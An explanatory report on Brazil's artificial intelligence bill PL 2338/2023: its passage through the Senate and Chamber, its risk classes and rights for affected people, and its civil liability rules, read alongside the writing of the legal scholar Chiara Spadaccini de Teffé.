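# Chiara Spadaccini de Teffé on Brazil's artificial intelligence bill (PL 2338/2023)

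## De Teffé's published work and the two AI bills

Chiara Spadaccini de Teffé is a Brazilian lawyer and scholar of civil and digital law. Her known writing on artificial intelligence mostly concerns who compensates the victim when an AI system causes damage. Brazil still has no general law on AI, though its Congress has had bills on the subject since 2019. PL 21/2020 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill), by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, passed the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, but was shelved in the Senate. PL 2338/2023, by Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, passed the Senate on 10 December 2024 and awaits a vote in the Chamber. It takes a risk-based approach, with legal duties that grow with the harm a use of AI could cause, and includes rights for the people affected and rules on civil liability. The version that the Senate passed (the "Senate text") differs from the bill Pacheco introduced.

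Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD (Law 13.709 of 2018), governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data and gives people rights over data about them. The data protection authority, the ANPD, enforces the LGPD and would also coordinate AI oversight under the Senate text.

De Teffé holds a master's degree and a doctorate in civil law from the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ), teaches civil and digital law at IBMEC, and coordinates the postgraduate course in digital law that the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) runs with UERJ. According to the biography in Branco and Teffé's *Inteligência Artificial e Sociedade Conectada* (2025), de Teffé also works as a lawyer and data protection consultant and sits on the data protection commission of the Rio bar association (OAB/RJ) and the city's data protection council. The biography lists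 two books by de Teffé, one on sensitive personal data and one on the right to one's image on the internet. According to the note in Teffé and Medon's *Responsabilidade civil e regulação de novas tecnologias* (2020), de Teffé was then a doctoral candidate who already taught at IBMEC and belonged to IBERC, an institute for the study of civil liability.

### The writings on AI

De Teffé's earliest piece on record is "Quem responde pelos danos causados pela IA?" ("Who answers for damage caused by AI?"), published on the legal news site JOTA on 24 October 2017. Teffé and Medon quote a passage from it about a European Parliament resolution of early 2017, which suggested compulsory insurance for robots, as already exists for cars. De Teffé writes that such a scheme would have to cover every possible link in the chain of responsibility, whereas ordinary insurance covers human acts and failures.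 A guarantee fund could pay for damage that no policy covered.

In 2019 de Teffé and Filipe Medon, then also a doctoral candidate at UERJ, wrote a chapter on the liability of company managers who use AI in business decisions. It appeared in *Inteligência artificial e direito*, edited by Ana Frazão and Caitlin Mulholland. De Teffé and Medon returned to the subject in the 2020 article, published in the journal *Revista Estudos Institucionais*, where they considered which liability rules should apply when managers delegate decisions to automated systems.

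The article is of limited use for understanding the bills because the journal accepted it on 11 November 2019, before PL 21/2020 existed. Some of its references have access dates of April 2020, so Teffé and Medon kept adding to it after acceptance, but PL 2338/2023 was still three years away. The article does describe Brazilian AI policy just before the bills. Brazil had signed up to the OECD's principles on AI in May 2019, and in December of that year the science ministry opened a public consultation on a national AI strategy. Teffé and Medon found these steps insufficient to settle which law governs damage caused by AI, and concluded that scholars and courts would have to provide guidance in the meantime.

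Of de Teffé's published work, the 2025 book deals most directly with PL 2338/2023, but she wrote none of its chapters, so they are not evidence of her own views. She coordinated the 368-page volume with Sérgio Branco, a co-founder and director of ITS Rio, and was one of its two copy-editors. The eighteen chapters, ten of them on AI, are each by a different student on the course that de Teffé coordinates. Elmano Rodrigues Pinheiro Filho, a specialist at the telecommunications regulator Anatel, wrote the opening chapter, on which authority should regulate AI in Brazil and how the bill deals with that question. Nina Ramalho Pinheiro wrote the chapter on the bill's copyright provisions.

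De Teffé's own writing in the book is the two-page presentation that she and Branco signed as coordinators on 2 December 2024. It summarises the chapters and names no bill. In describing the chapters on algorithmic racism and discrimination, Branco and de Teffé write of the "urgency" of regulation that promotes fair and responsible AI, so they both favour having rules, but they don't specify which ones. They also state that each text is the sole responsibility of its author and does not necessarily reflect the opinion of ITS Rio or its members. The Senate voted eight days after they signed the presentation, so the chapters almost certainly discuss earlier drafts and not the Senate text.

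General web searches for de Teffé's name bring up no article, column, interview or lecture on either bill, but such searches can easily miss a recorded class or a bar association event.

### From PL 21/2020 to PL 2338/2023

RedeGN's 2023 opinion piece *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* lists Bismarck's bill, PL 21/2020, alongside PL 5.051/2019, by Senator Styvenson Valentim, and PL 872/2021, by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo. Of the three, only Bismarck's had already passed the Chamber.

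The Senate chose to rewrite all three together. In 2022 its president set up a commission of jurists to help draft a substitute, the Brazilian term for a text that replaces the bill under discussion. The commission took evidence during its work. Its eighth meeting, on 10 June 2022, was an international seminar with a panel on data protection and AI regulation (Senado Federal, 2022). The commission's work led to a new bill, PL 2338/2023, sponsored by Pacheco, who was by then president of the Senate. According to RedeGN, the bill reflects the jurists' conclusions. PL 21/2020 remained pending, and the Senate considered the two bills together.

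On 15 August 2023 the Senate approved a temporary committee on AI. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), the committee had 120 days to examine the bills connected with the jurists' final report, but it took almost sixteen months. The number of bills grew, and the preliminary report prepared by the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, in 2024 covered ten, according to another Senado Federal transcript.

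Gomes's office presented a substitute on 24 April 2024. ITS Rio, where de Teffé coordinates the digital law course, completed a critical response, *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), on 8 May. The note describes the draft as following a version of the European Union's AI Act while leaving out much of what that law does to encourage innovation. ITS Rio proposes a different structure, built around competition, risk control and support for innovation, and asks Congress not to fix grades of risk in advance.

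The draft said that the competent bodies "may" authorise regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies test new products under adapted rules. ITS Rio wanted this changed to "must", with at least one sandbox guaranteed and priority access for start-ups and small firms. The draft also exempted research only until someone put the results on the market, and the institute wanted the exemption to continue after that if the purpose remained exclusively scientific. It complained that senators had held hearings and received technical notes without formally reporting which suggestions they accepted and why. It pointed to the consultations behind the LGPD and the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's framework law for the internet, as a better model.

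The note does not establish de Teffé's opinion of the bill, because it lists no author and scholars do not necessarily agree with everything their institute submits to a senator.

### The Senate vote

On 18 June 2024, the committee's members took time to study Gomes's report, and on 4 July Gomes read out a revised version. The work then stopped for months. Brasil de Fato, a news site, reported resistance from the National Confederation of Industry and from Google and Meta. On 27 November, Gomes presented an opinion on the later amendments. By the time the committee was ready to vote, the Senate had numbered 149 amendments to the bill, three of which had been withdrawn.

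The committee was due to vote on 3 December. Congresso em Foco, a site that covers Congress, reported that members from both the government and the opposition objected to two points in the report, and that Gomes gave the two sides 48 hours to respond. The dispute was over passages that required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. The two sides reached a deal on 5 December, and Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes withdrew some passages to get it. The committee could then approve the bill by symbolic vote, a procedure for agreed texts that does not record individual votes. On the same day, the full Senate voted to treat the bill as urgent.

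The Senate approved the bill in a floor vote five days later, on 10 December. By then it had attracted nearly 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato (2024).

After adopting a substitute on the same subject, the Senate declared Bismarck's bill, PL 21/2020, overtaken and archived it. Anything scholars wrote about that bill is now commentary on an archived text. Only PL 2338/2023 went forward, and the Senate sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023).

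### In the Chamber since 2025

Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, gave the bill to a special committee in May 2025. Congresso em Foco (2025) identified Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the committee's rapporteur and Luísa Canziani as its chair. It also reported that such committees normally have the equivalent of 40 floor sessions to finish, with extensions possible. The research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September.

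The committee held hearings but ended 2025 without voting on the bill, although Ribeiro had said it would vote. Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) warned that Brazil would go into the 2026 elections without settled rules on AI, and that Congress and the courts might clash over the lack of rules.

Motta postponed the floor vote on 9 June 2026. Ribeiro's report was unfinished, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). The Senate's agreement matters because the bill began there, so any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the senators, who could reject them.

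By mid-July the vote had been postponed again, until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described companies as having no general AI law while facing strict and immediate demands from the Superior Electoral Court for the campaign. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

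On 23 November, after the elections, the columnist Matheus Leitão reported that the bill was still stalled and attributed the delay to a well-organised group of deputies aligned with the technology platforms. According to Leitão's *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026), the group is targeting both the AI bill and PL 4.675/2025, which would set competition rules for large digital companies and create a unit to supervise them inside Cade, the antitrust authority.

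Days later the Chamber passed the digital markets competition bill. Motta welcomed the result on 3 December, in Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, and stressed that the text forbids interference with content moderation or freedom of expression. If the same deputies oppose both bills, their opposition alone probably does not explain why the AI bill is stuck, and the reasons Motta gave in June may still be part of the explanation. News of the digital markets vote is easy to mistake for news of the AI bill. As of 5 December 2026 the Chamber had not voted on PL 2338/2023, and the Senate text remained the latest version approved by either house.

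## Risk classes, rights of affected persons and data protection

PL 21/2020 had only ten articles, with its aims, foundations and principles in Articles 3 to 5, according to Gomes's 2024 report to the Senate committee. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) recall in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that much of the private sector wanted a law of principles in 2021 and 2022, without any mechanism for regulating risk. The two replied at Senate hearings that a federal law would be ineffective without specific rules for the most dangerous uses. Both write for Data Privacy Brasil, which contributed to the jurists' draft and supports PL 2338/2023, so they are participants in this dispute as well as useful guides to the text.

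Under PL 2338/2023, a company's duties depend mainly on the risk class of its system. The bill also contains principles, twelve in the version Pacheco introduced and seventeen in the Senate text. Zanatta and Rielli analysed the committee's text, but their account should also hold for the Senate text, because Senado Federal's official record shows only a drafting change to Article 44 on the floor.

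### How the bill sorts systems

Classification begins with a preliminary assessment, in which a company works out the risk class of its own system. In the bill as introduced, every supplier had to do this before putting a system on the market or into service (Article 13). A supplier that concluded its system was not high-risk had to document its reasoning. The authority could reclassify the system, and the supplier risked penalties if the assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

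Article 12 of the Senate text makes this assessment optional, though carrying it out counts as good practice and can earn a company benefits such as priority treatment in conformity procedures. CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, which includes government, business and civil society, finds this contradictory because risk-based regulation relies on companies to manage part of the risk, yet the text excuses them from assessing it. CGI.br wants the assessment to be mandatory and stresses that it can be simple. A company would compare its system with the legal lists, perhaps using a model form from the regulator. Skipping the assessment would not take a system off the high-risk list, but the company could then overlook duties that apply to it.

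Some uses carry excessive risk, and the bill bans them. Pacheco's version banned three (Article 14):

- subliminal techniques that lead people to act dangerously;
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of specific groups, such as those linked to age or disability;
- universal scoring by public authorities that governs access to goods, services and public policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way.

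Article 13 of the Senate text adds autonomous weapons, systems meant to help produce child sexual abuse material, and systems meant to assess from people's traits or past behaviour whether they will commit crimes. Pacheco's version had treated that last use as high-risk, and therefore lawful under conditions.

The Senate weakened the bill's protections against facial recognition in public places. Pacheco's version allowed continuous remote biometric identification for public security only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation, in connection with an individual prosecution (Article 15). The Senate text bans real-time identification but lists four exceptions that no longer depend on a separate law, including the search for missing persons and the recapture of escaped defendants. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations, objects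 in *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) that the exceptions would legalise much of what the police already do. It also points out that the text assigns these uses no risk class and no governance rules.

The coalition also criticizes Article 13 because several of its bans apply only to systems built "with the purpose of" causing the harm, and purpose is hard to prove. A tool that can generate child abuse images would escape the ban if its developer had not designed it for that. The same article partly closes this gap by requiring developers to take measures against banned uses of their systems.

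The next class, high risk, covers twelve uses in Article 14 of the Senate text, down from fourteen in Article 17 of the bill as introduced. Both lists include hiring and dismissal, access to education and to essential services, emergency dispatch, medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and border control. The Senate narrowed several entries. Medical systems now count only if they involve significant risks to health, and tools that help judges only if they endanger individual freedoms or the democratic rule of law. The original list included biometric identification in general, but the Senate kept only emotion recognition. It also removed credit scoring.

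High-risk systems carry added duties. In the version Pacheco introduced, published by Senado Federal, companies would have to document how the system was built, keep automatic logs, test its reliability and check its data for bias. The people overseeing it had to be able to override its output or stop it (Article 20). Companies also had to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of what the system could do to people's rights (Articles 22 to 26). It had four stages:

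1. preparation;
2. identifying the risks;
3. mitigating them;
4. monitoring.

Functionally independent professionals would assess each system by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the benefits, and would update the assessment throughout the system's life. The authority would receive every assessment, and the conclusions would be public except for trade secrets.

The Senate text keeps the impact assessment but makes it more flexible. Zanatta and Rielli explain that each company's share of the work depends on its role in the supply chain, and that companies can choose their own method as long as they meet minimum requirements. A later regulation will determine when they must show the result to their sector's regulator.

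All other systems fall into a residual class with few duties. According to CGI.br, the operator of a system that is not high-risk, generative or general-purpose only has to inform people that they are interacting with it, protect their data and avoid discrimination. Other laws already contain some of the corresponding rights.

Articles 15 and 16 let the authorities add uses to the high-risk list after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis, and the regulator for each sector handles the technical details in its own market. Zanatta and Rielli describe pressure, possibly with the federal government's support, to weaken the power to add uses, and Brasil de Fato published a warning about the same move. The power survived in the committee's text. That text still has a large gap because Article 77, as CGI.br reads it, leaves systems that moderate online content to a separate law.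 CGI.br wants the article deleted so that regulators can deal with these systems.

### What affected persons can demand

Affected persons include people who don't use the system themselves, such as a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects or a passer-by whom a camera misidentifies. Pacheco's version gave all affected persons the same rights, whatever the system's risk class, while the Senate text divides the rights into two groups.

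| Right | Bill as introduced | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the use of AI | Every system (Article 7) | Every system, except those solely for cybersecurity and cyber defence |
| Privacy and data protection | Every system (Article 5) | Every system |
| Non-discrimination and correction of bias | Every system (Article 12) | Every system |
| Explanation of an output | Every system (Article 8) | High-risk systems only |
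| Contestation and review | Any system, if the output has relevant legal effects or a significant impact (Article 9) | High-risk systems only |
| Human review | Any system, on the same condition (Article 10) | High-risk systems only |

Under Pacheco's version, whether someone could contest an output depended on how it affected them, whereas in the Senate text it depends on the system's risk class. Someone who suffers a serious loss because of a system outside Article 14 therefore has no right under the bill to an explanation or human review. This makes the contents of the high-risk list far more important than they were in 2023, and it also makes the optional preliminary assessment more important.

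The right to an explanation also became vaguer. As introduced, Article 8 gave the company fifteen days to answer, extendable once by another fifteen, and required the answer to cover the system's logic, how much the system contributed to the decision, the data and their source, the criteria and, where appropriate, their weights. The Senate text requires a free explanation in simple language within a reasonable time. The authorities will set the deadlines, which under Article 7 can vary with the size of the company, and trade secrets can limit the answer.

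Pacheco's original version of the bill excused a company from human review if it could prove that such review was impossible and found another effective way to re-examine the decision. A human had to make any final decision that was irreversible or that endangered life or physical integrity (Article 11). In the Senate text, the right to human review depends on the context, the risks and the state of the technology.

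The right to non-discrimination covers indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a particular group. Under Pacheco's version, people could also contest inferences based on unsuitable data or statistically unreliable methods (Article 9).

### Article 20 of the LGPD

As Teffé and Medon set out in 2020, Article 20 of the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, already lets people request a review of decisions that are based solely on automated processing of their personal data and affect their interests. These expressly include decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. Teffé and Medon present Article 20 as an attempt to reconcile this protection with trade secrecy.

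Scholars disagree about whether Article 20 also contains a "right to explanation", and Teffé and Medon do not settle the dispute. They report that part of the legal literature finds such a right there "to a certain extent", deriving it from the LGPD's principle of transparency, which guarantees people clear and accessible information about how others process their data. The principle exempts commercial and industrial secrets, so even if the right exists, a company could withhold some of what an applicant would want to know.

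Teffé and Medon are more openly concerned about who carries out the review. When the president signed Law 13.853 on 8 July 2019, a veto appeared to remove human review. They quote the journalist Cristina De Luca, who reported that Brasscom, the association of information technology companies, had asked for the veto. Brasscom held that mandatory human review would have a "perverse impact" on start-ups and slow the adoption of AI. De Luca thought it absurd to let one algorithm review another's decision. Even the text that Congress had approved left the data protection authority to regulate when human review was required. According to the same passage, the data protection scholar Danilo Doneda feared that people would have no human review until the authority acted.

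Teffé and Medon compare Article 20 with recital 71 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. A recital explains a law's purpose but does not create a duty by itself, so the comparison is more with the GDPR's stated aims than with its binding rules. Recital 71 takes a stronger position than Article 20, stating that people should have the right not to be subject to an automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows automated decisions, people should be able to obtain human intervention, put their point of view, receive an explanation and contest the result. The recital also says that children should not be subject to such decisions, a precaution that Teffé and Medon find missing from the Brazilian law.

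The recital also calls on companies to use sound statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects. This leads to the article's main conclusion on the subject, that the data matter at least as much as the algorithm. Teffé and Medon argue that designing a supposedly neutral algorithm is useless if its database is biased from the start. They mention Google Photos, which labelled Black people as gorillas, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist and antisemitic messages within hours of its launch on Twitter.

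Their hiring example explains the mechanism better. An employer who wants software to find "good" employees must first define "good" as something measurable, such as higher sales or longer service. The software then learns from past hiring decisions and from the labels people gave past employees. If those judgments were prejudiced, the software reproduces the prejudice while looking objective. Teffé and Medon use "mathwashing" for the assumption that a model contains no subjective judgment because it involves mathematics. They also quote Doneda and colleagues, who add that sorting people into statistical groups can itself produce discriminatory results, even unintentionally.

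If this diagnosis is right, reviewing individual decisions leaves the cause in place, because a second review using the same biased data may well produce the same result. The duties in Pacheco's version to manage data and test for bias address the cause more directly. Teffé and Medon, who wrote before the bill, proposed giving real effect to the rights and principles already in the LGPD.

The bill overlaps with the LGPD by design. Pacheco's version refers to the LGPD for the right to correct inaccurate data and to have excessive data blocked or deleted, and the Senate text refers to it for the right to data protection. In its preliminary analysis of the bill, the ANPD noted "several points of interaction" with the LGPD and argued that its own role in protecting personal data made it a key authority for regulating AI.

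### A refused loan

Suppose that a bank's software turns down an online loan application and no employee takes part in the decision.

Under Article 20 the applicant can request a review, because the decision was wholly automated, used personal data and concerned credit. Since the 2019 veto, the bank can apparently have another program do the review. The applicant can also ask why the software refused the loan, but how much the bank has to reveal depends on the disputed right to explanation and on trade secrecy. If an employee had made the final decision after seeing the software's score, the applicant might have no claim under Article 20, because the decision would not rest solely on automated processing.

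The bill as introduced would have added further protections. It listed the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk (Article 17, V), so the bank would have needed an impact assessment and bias checks. Before applying, the applicant would have learned that the process was automated and which categories of personal data it used. After the refusal, the applicant could have demanded an explanation within fifteen days, corrected wrong data, contested unreasonable inferences and requested human review. None of this depended on the decision being wholly automated. Article 8 covered how much the system had contributed to the decision, so it would also have applied to the case with the employee.

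The Senate text gives credit applicants much less protection than the earlier version. Because credit scoring is no longer on the high-risk list, the bill's rights to explanation, contestation and human review would not apply. The bill would add only a right to information about the use of AI and protection against discrimination. For data protection, it refers applicants to the LGPD, and therefore to Article 20.

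The applicant might still obtain them in two ways. First, the high-risk list includes systems that determine access to essential private services, and a lawyer could argue that a loan is one. The argument looks weak, because Pacheco's version listed credit separately from essential services, which suggests that its drafters did not consider credit one of them. Second, the authorities could add credit scoring under Article 15. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants the Chamber to put credit scoring back in the law itself, citing studies that show a high risk of unfair discrimination and pointing out that people often need credit to exercise other rights.

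### The cost to innovation

The main objection to these duties is that they burden companies and slow the adoption of AI. Senator Marcos Rogério raised it in December 2024 when proposing to delete the provisions protecting workers, arguing that they "create excessive bureaucracy". Gomes rejected the amendments. But Zanatta and Rielli report that the rapporteur had already removed several protections the previous week, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry. These included measures on mass layoffs and workers' participation in impact reports. Brasscom had successfully used much the same argument against human review in 2019.

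Rights groups answer that the heavy duties fall on a minority of systems. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) presents regulation as a way both to prevent structural discrimination and to let AI serve innovation and scientific progress. The coalition's 2025 briefing argues that Article 1 already exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so a compulsory preliminary assessment would not affect innovation at that stage. This is fair, but start-ups still have costs after their products go on sale.

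The bill offers simplified procedures for small companies. CGI.br lists several, including different criteria for small firms and start-ups (Article 67) and simplified regimes for some research and public-interest projects (Article 73). In *PL 2338/2023 Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*, a presentation to the Chamber from the president's communications secretariat, Pita praised the text as more flexible after the Senate's changes. Coalizão Direitos na Rede accepts a lighter preliminary assessment for small firms but not lighter duties for the high-risk products they sell. It argues that large groups could otherwise avoid the rules by leaving risky development to small firms and buying them later.

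De Teffé has made no known public statement on the bill's risk model or its rights. The closest evidence is the 2020 article, which could support either side. Teffé and Medon warn that a pessimistic legal approach to technology can hold back tools that would improve people's lives and make business decisions more efficient. They also want the law to address harm both before and after it occurs, which means examining the duties of those who develop and apply AI. They argue that regulation should not rely on law alone. Following the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, they count the market, social norms and the architecture of the technology as regulating forces too, and they favour ethical principles, technical standards and less rigid rules.

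That last preference is arguably closer to a law based on principles than to one with fixed lists of high-risk uses. But the article does not discuss risk classes, and its conclusion recommends professional training, ethics structures inside companies and a national agenda for AI. Congress could adopt these measures with or without the duties in PL 2338/2023.

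## Who pays for damage caused by AI

Risk assessments and explanations may prevent some harm, but compensation depends on civil liability, the branch of private law that determines when one person must pay for damage to another. Civil liability is the main subject of de Teffé's writing on AI, but no known text or statement by de Teffé deals with the liability clauses of either bill.

### Fault and risk in existing law

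Under strict liability, a victim must prove damage and a causal link to the defendant's conduct. Fault-based liability also requires proof of negligence or intent.

Article 927 of the Civil Code contains both rules. Its general rule requires anyone who causes damage through an unlawful act to repair it, which usually means the victim must prove fault. Its sole paragraph removes the need for fault where a statute says so, or where the defendant's normal activity by its nature creates risks for other people.

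Scholars disagree about how much risk the clause requires. Teffé and Medon quote Anderson Schreiber, a civil law professor at UERJ, who reserves it for activities with a high degree of risk, such as those involving explosives or nuclear energy. Nelson Rosenvald of IBERC, the civil liability institute, reads it more broadly. At a hearing of the Senate's commission of jurists on 13 May 2022, he argued that a potential for harm is enough and gave discrimination by an AI system as an example (Senado Federal, *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022).

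The Consumer Defence Code (Law 8.078 of 1990) also imposes strict liability, but only for defects. Under Article 12, manufacturers and importers must pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. A product can be defective because of its design or because it came with poor information about its risks. Doctors and other independent professionals are liable only if they were at fault. Gisela Sampaio, a lawyer and UERJ professor, told the same hearing that consumer claims have made strict liability so common that it is no longer the exception.

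Claimants normally have to prove their case. Article 42 of the LGPD lets a judge shift the burden of proof to the defendant in data protection claims, for instance when proving the case would be too onerous for the victim.

### The argument of the 2020 article

Teffé and Medon first note that a system that learns from experience can produce results its programmers could not foresee, which makes it hard to say who was careless. They list the defendants other scholars have proposed: the owner of the intellectual property, the designer or manufacturer, the seller, the business that exploits the system, the owner of the device, the user, the person who trained the system and the robot itself. They take no side on whether machines should have legal personality.

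They see no general solution, at least at first. Courts would have to decide case by case, depending on who was involved, what duties each had, and the type and degree of the system's autonomy.

Teffé and Medon then apply several existing rules to the problem. Under Article 936 of the Civil Code, the owner or keeper of an animal pays for the damage it does, unless the victim was at fault or there was force majeure. By analogy, whoever is responsible for an AI system would bear the risk of its unpredictability. They also report the objection that AI works more like human reasoning than like animal instinct. The Consumer Defence Code is easier to apply if the product has a defect, and the American law professor David Vladeck would presume a defect from the damage. But a self-learning system can cause harm without any failure by its producer, so some scholars think defects are the wrong test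 for such cases.

The article draws here on de Teffé's 2017 JOTA column about "development risk", meaning dangers that even the most advanced science could not detect when a product went on sale. Some hold that the supplier should not pay for these, because no consumer can legitimately expect more safety than current knowledge allows. Others answer that this would leave consumers, who know little about the technology, to bear its uncertainty alone. The article presents both views but doesn't argue for either.

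Teffé and Medon are much firmer on the liability of managers. Article 153 of the corporations law (Law 6.404 of 1976) requires managers to act with care and diligence, and Article 1.016 of the Civil Code makes them liable to the company and to third parties for fault. Teffé and Medon argue that managers can be at fault for choosing a bad system, feeding it poor data, following it uncritically or ignoring it. In their example, a company has decided to let an algorithm rank potential business partners. If a manager makes a deal with a firm that the algorithm rated unsuitable, the manager might be liable for the loss.

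This duty concerns how managers decide, so a manager who chose the system prudently and supervised it is not liable even if it causes damage. Teffé and Medon defend this by arguing that managers must be able to take some risks, or too few people would want the job. They also quote the law professor Ana Frazão, who says a company breaches its duty of diligence if it adopts an algorithm without knowing how it acts, or fails to monitor the results. That standard is hard to meet if even the programmers cannot foresee what the system will do. In practice, diligence would probably require testing, monitoring and limits on what the system decides alone.

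If everyone was careful, fault-based liability leaves the victim with nothing. The compulsory insurance and guarantee fund that de Teffé discussed in 2017 could fill this gap, because they could pay without a finding of negligence. She was explaining the European Parliament's proposal more than arguing for it, and the passage has little detail on how such a scheme would work. At the 2022 hearing Schreiber, a long-standing supporter of insurance, asked what kind of policy would work best, who would contribute to a fund and who would manage it. Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at PUC-Rio, thought those who benefit from AI should pay.

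In their 2020 article, Teffé and Medon support fault-based liability for managers and strict liability for defective consumer products, but leave the remaining cases open and adopt neither rule for AI as a whole. They want the liability rules reassessed to encourage innovation and secure adequate compensation. Above all, they want lawyers to examine how much autonomy a company gives its systems, since delegating a decision to a seemingly neutral machine can hide biased data.

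### Three legislative answers

The version of PL 21/2020 that the Chamber passed required liability rules for developers and operators of AI systems to follow the fault-based model, with exceptions for consumer relations and the state (Article 6, VI).

All four speakers on the 2022 liability panel rejected this, according to Senado Federal. Schreiber compared it to putting every use of medical techniques under a single liability regime. Mulholland objected that victims would have to prove negligence even though the systems are opaque. But the speakers were not asking for strict liability in every case. Sampaio contrasted the maker of a fully autonomous car with a doctor who consults an app and then chooses the treatment, and doubted that one rule could suit both.

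The version of PL 2338/2023 that Pacheco introduced, published by Senado Federal, tied liability to the risk classes. Article 27 required a system's suppliers (who develop it) and operators (who use it in their own name or for their own benefit) to compensate in full for damage it caused, whatever its degree of autonomy. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, their liability was strict, "to the extent of their participation in the damage". For other systems, the bill presumed fault, and the supplier or operator had to prove it had taken care.

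Article 28 released companies from liability if they could prove they had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it. It also released them if the damage came exclusively from the victim or a third party, or from an external event beyond their control. Article 29 kept consumer cases under the Consumer Defence Code.

The Senate text drops this scheme and relies almost entirely on the existing codes instead. Article 35 leaves consumer relations to the Consumer Defence Code, and Article 36 leaves other cases to the Civil Code and special laws. Article 39 preserves the liability rules in those special laws, and Article 38 keeps companies liable for damage during tests in a regulatory sandbox.

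One of the two additions, the sole paragraph of Article 36, requires courts to choose the liability regime by considering the system's level of autonomy, its degree of risk, and the nature of the parties, including whether they already have their own regime. Autonomy, which made no difference to the duty to pay in Pacheco's version, can now affect which regime applies.

The other addition concerns the burden of proof. Under Article 37, the judge "will" reverse it when the victim is in a weak position, or when the way the system works makes proof excessively onerous. Under the LGPD, the judge only "may" do so. The reversal in Article 37 also covers every requirement of liability, including causation.

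Article 36 resembles the 2020 article, in which liability also depends on the parties and the system's autonomy. There is no known evidence that de Teffé and Medon influenced the clause or that de Teffé supports it. Medon sat on the commission of jurists, but that commission drafted the liability scheme based on risk classes, which the Senate later dropped.

### A rejected candidate

A company buys a CV-screening program and lets it reject applicants without human review. The developer trained it on past hiring decisions that disadvantaged women, and it rejects a qualified woman. She sues the company and the developer. The Consumer Defence Code probably does not apply, because she bought nothing from either.

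| | What she must prove | How the companies can avoid paying | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL 21/2020 | Damage, causation and fault | By defeating her proof of any of these | Whichever company was at fault |
| PL 2338/2023 as introduced | Damage and causation | By proving a defence in Article 28 | Both, each according to its part in the damage |
| Senate text | Damage, and grounds for reversing the burden of proof | If the burden shifts, by disproving causation or, under a fault-based regime, by proving care | Whichever company the court holds liable under the Civil Code, possibly both jointly |

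Under PL 21/2020, she would have to show, for example, that the developer never checked the data for bias or that the employer never monitored whom the program rejected. The companies hold most of that evidence. Article 42 of the LGPD might help her, since the program processes her personal data, but that would be at the judge's discretion.

Under Pacheco's version, the rejected applicant would not have had to prove fault, because recruitment was on the high-risk list (Article 17, III). She might still have had to prove that the bias caused her rejection, because Article 27 expressly reversed the burden of proof only for fault, and only for systems outside the high-risk class. If each company owed only its own share, she could also have lost part of the compensation when one of them could not pay.

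Hiring is still high-risk in the Senate text, and the program decided without a human. Both facts favour strict liability under the risk clause in Article 927. The employer could use Schreiber's narrower reading to argue that sorting CVs is nothing like handling explosives. But the candidate could cite Schreiber's 2022 evidence, in which he told the jurists that AI would be subject to strict liability.

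Even if the court required fault, Article 37 could force the companies to prove they had taken care. It could also force them to disprove causation. If the court held them jointly liable, she could claim the whole sum from either company. She might do better than under Pacheco's version, but she would not know which regime applied until a court decided.

She must show damage under any of the three texts, and the employer may argue that she would not have got the job anyway. A claim for the discrimination itself would avoid this problem, since Brazilian law also compensates non-material harm.

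Teffé and Medon, who use hiring software as their example of bias, hold that people who feed bad data into a system may be liable. Under their argument, a manager who bought such software would be personally liable only for choosing or supervising it carelessly. They do not decide which liability regime should govern a job candidate's claim against the company.

### Can courts manage with the existing codes?

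Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, argues that judges need more guidance. On this view, the Senate text mostly restates rules that would apply anyway and leaves judges to resolve the difficult questions, so their decisions may conflict. Article 37 is an improvement, but it does not define how much technical difficulty justifies reversing the burden of proof. Victims who can afford expert evidence may therefore fare better.

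Causation is a particular concern because a generative system selects its output by probability, so a victim often cannot reconstruct how it reached a harmful result. Mulholland suggests presuming causation if the defendant's activity created a risk and the damage is typical of that risk. The rejected candidate might then only have to show that the program systematically marked women down, without proving what happened to her own CV.

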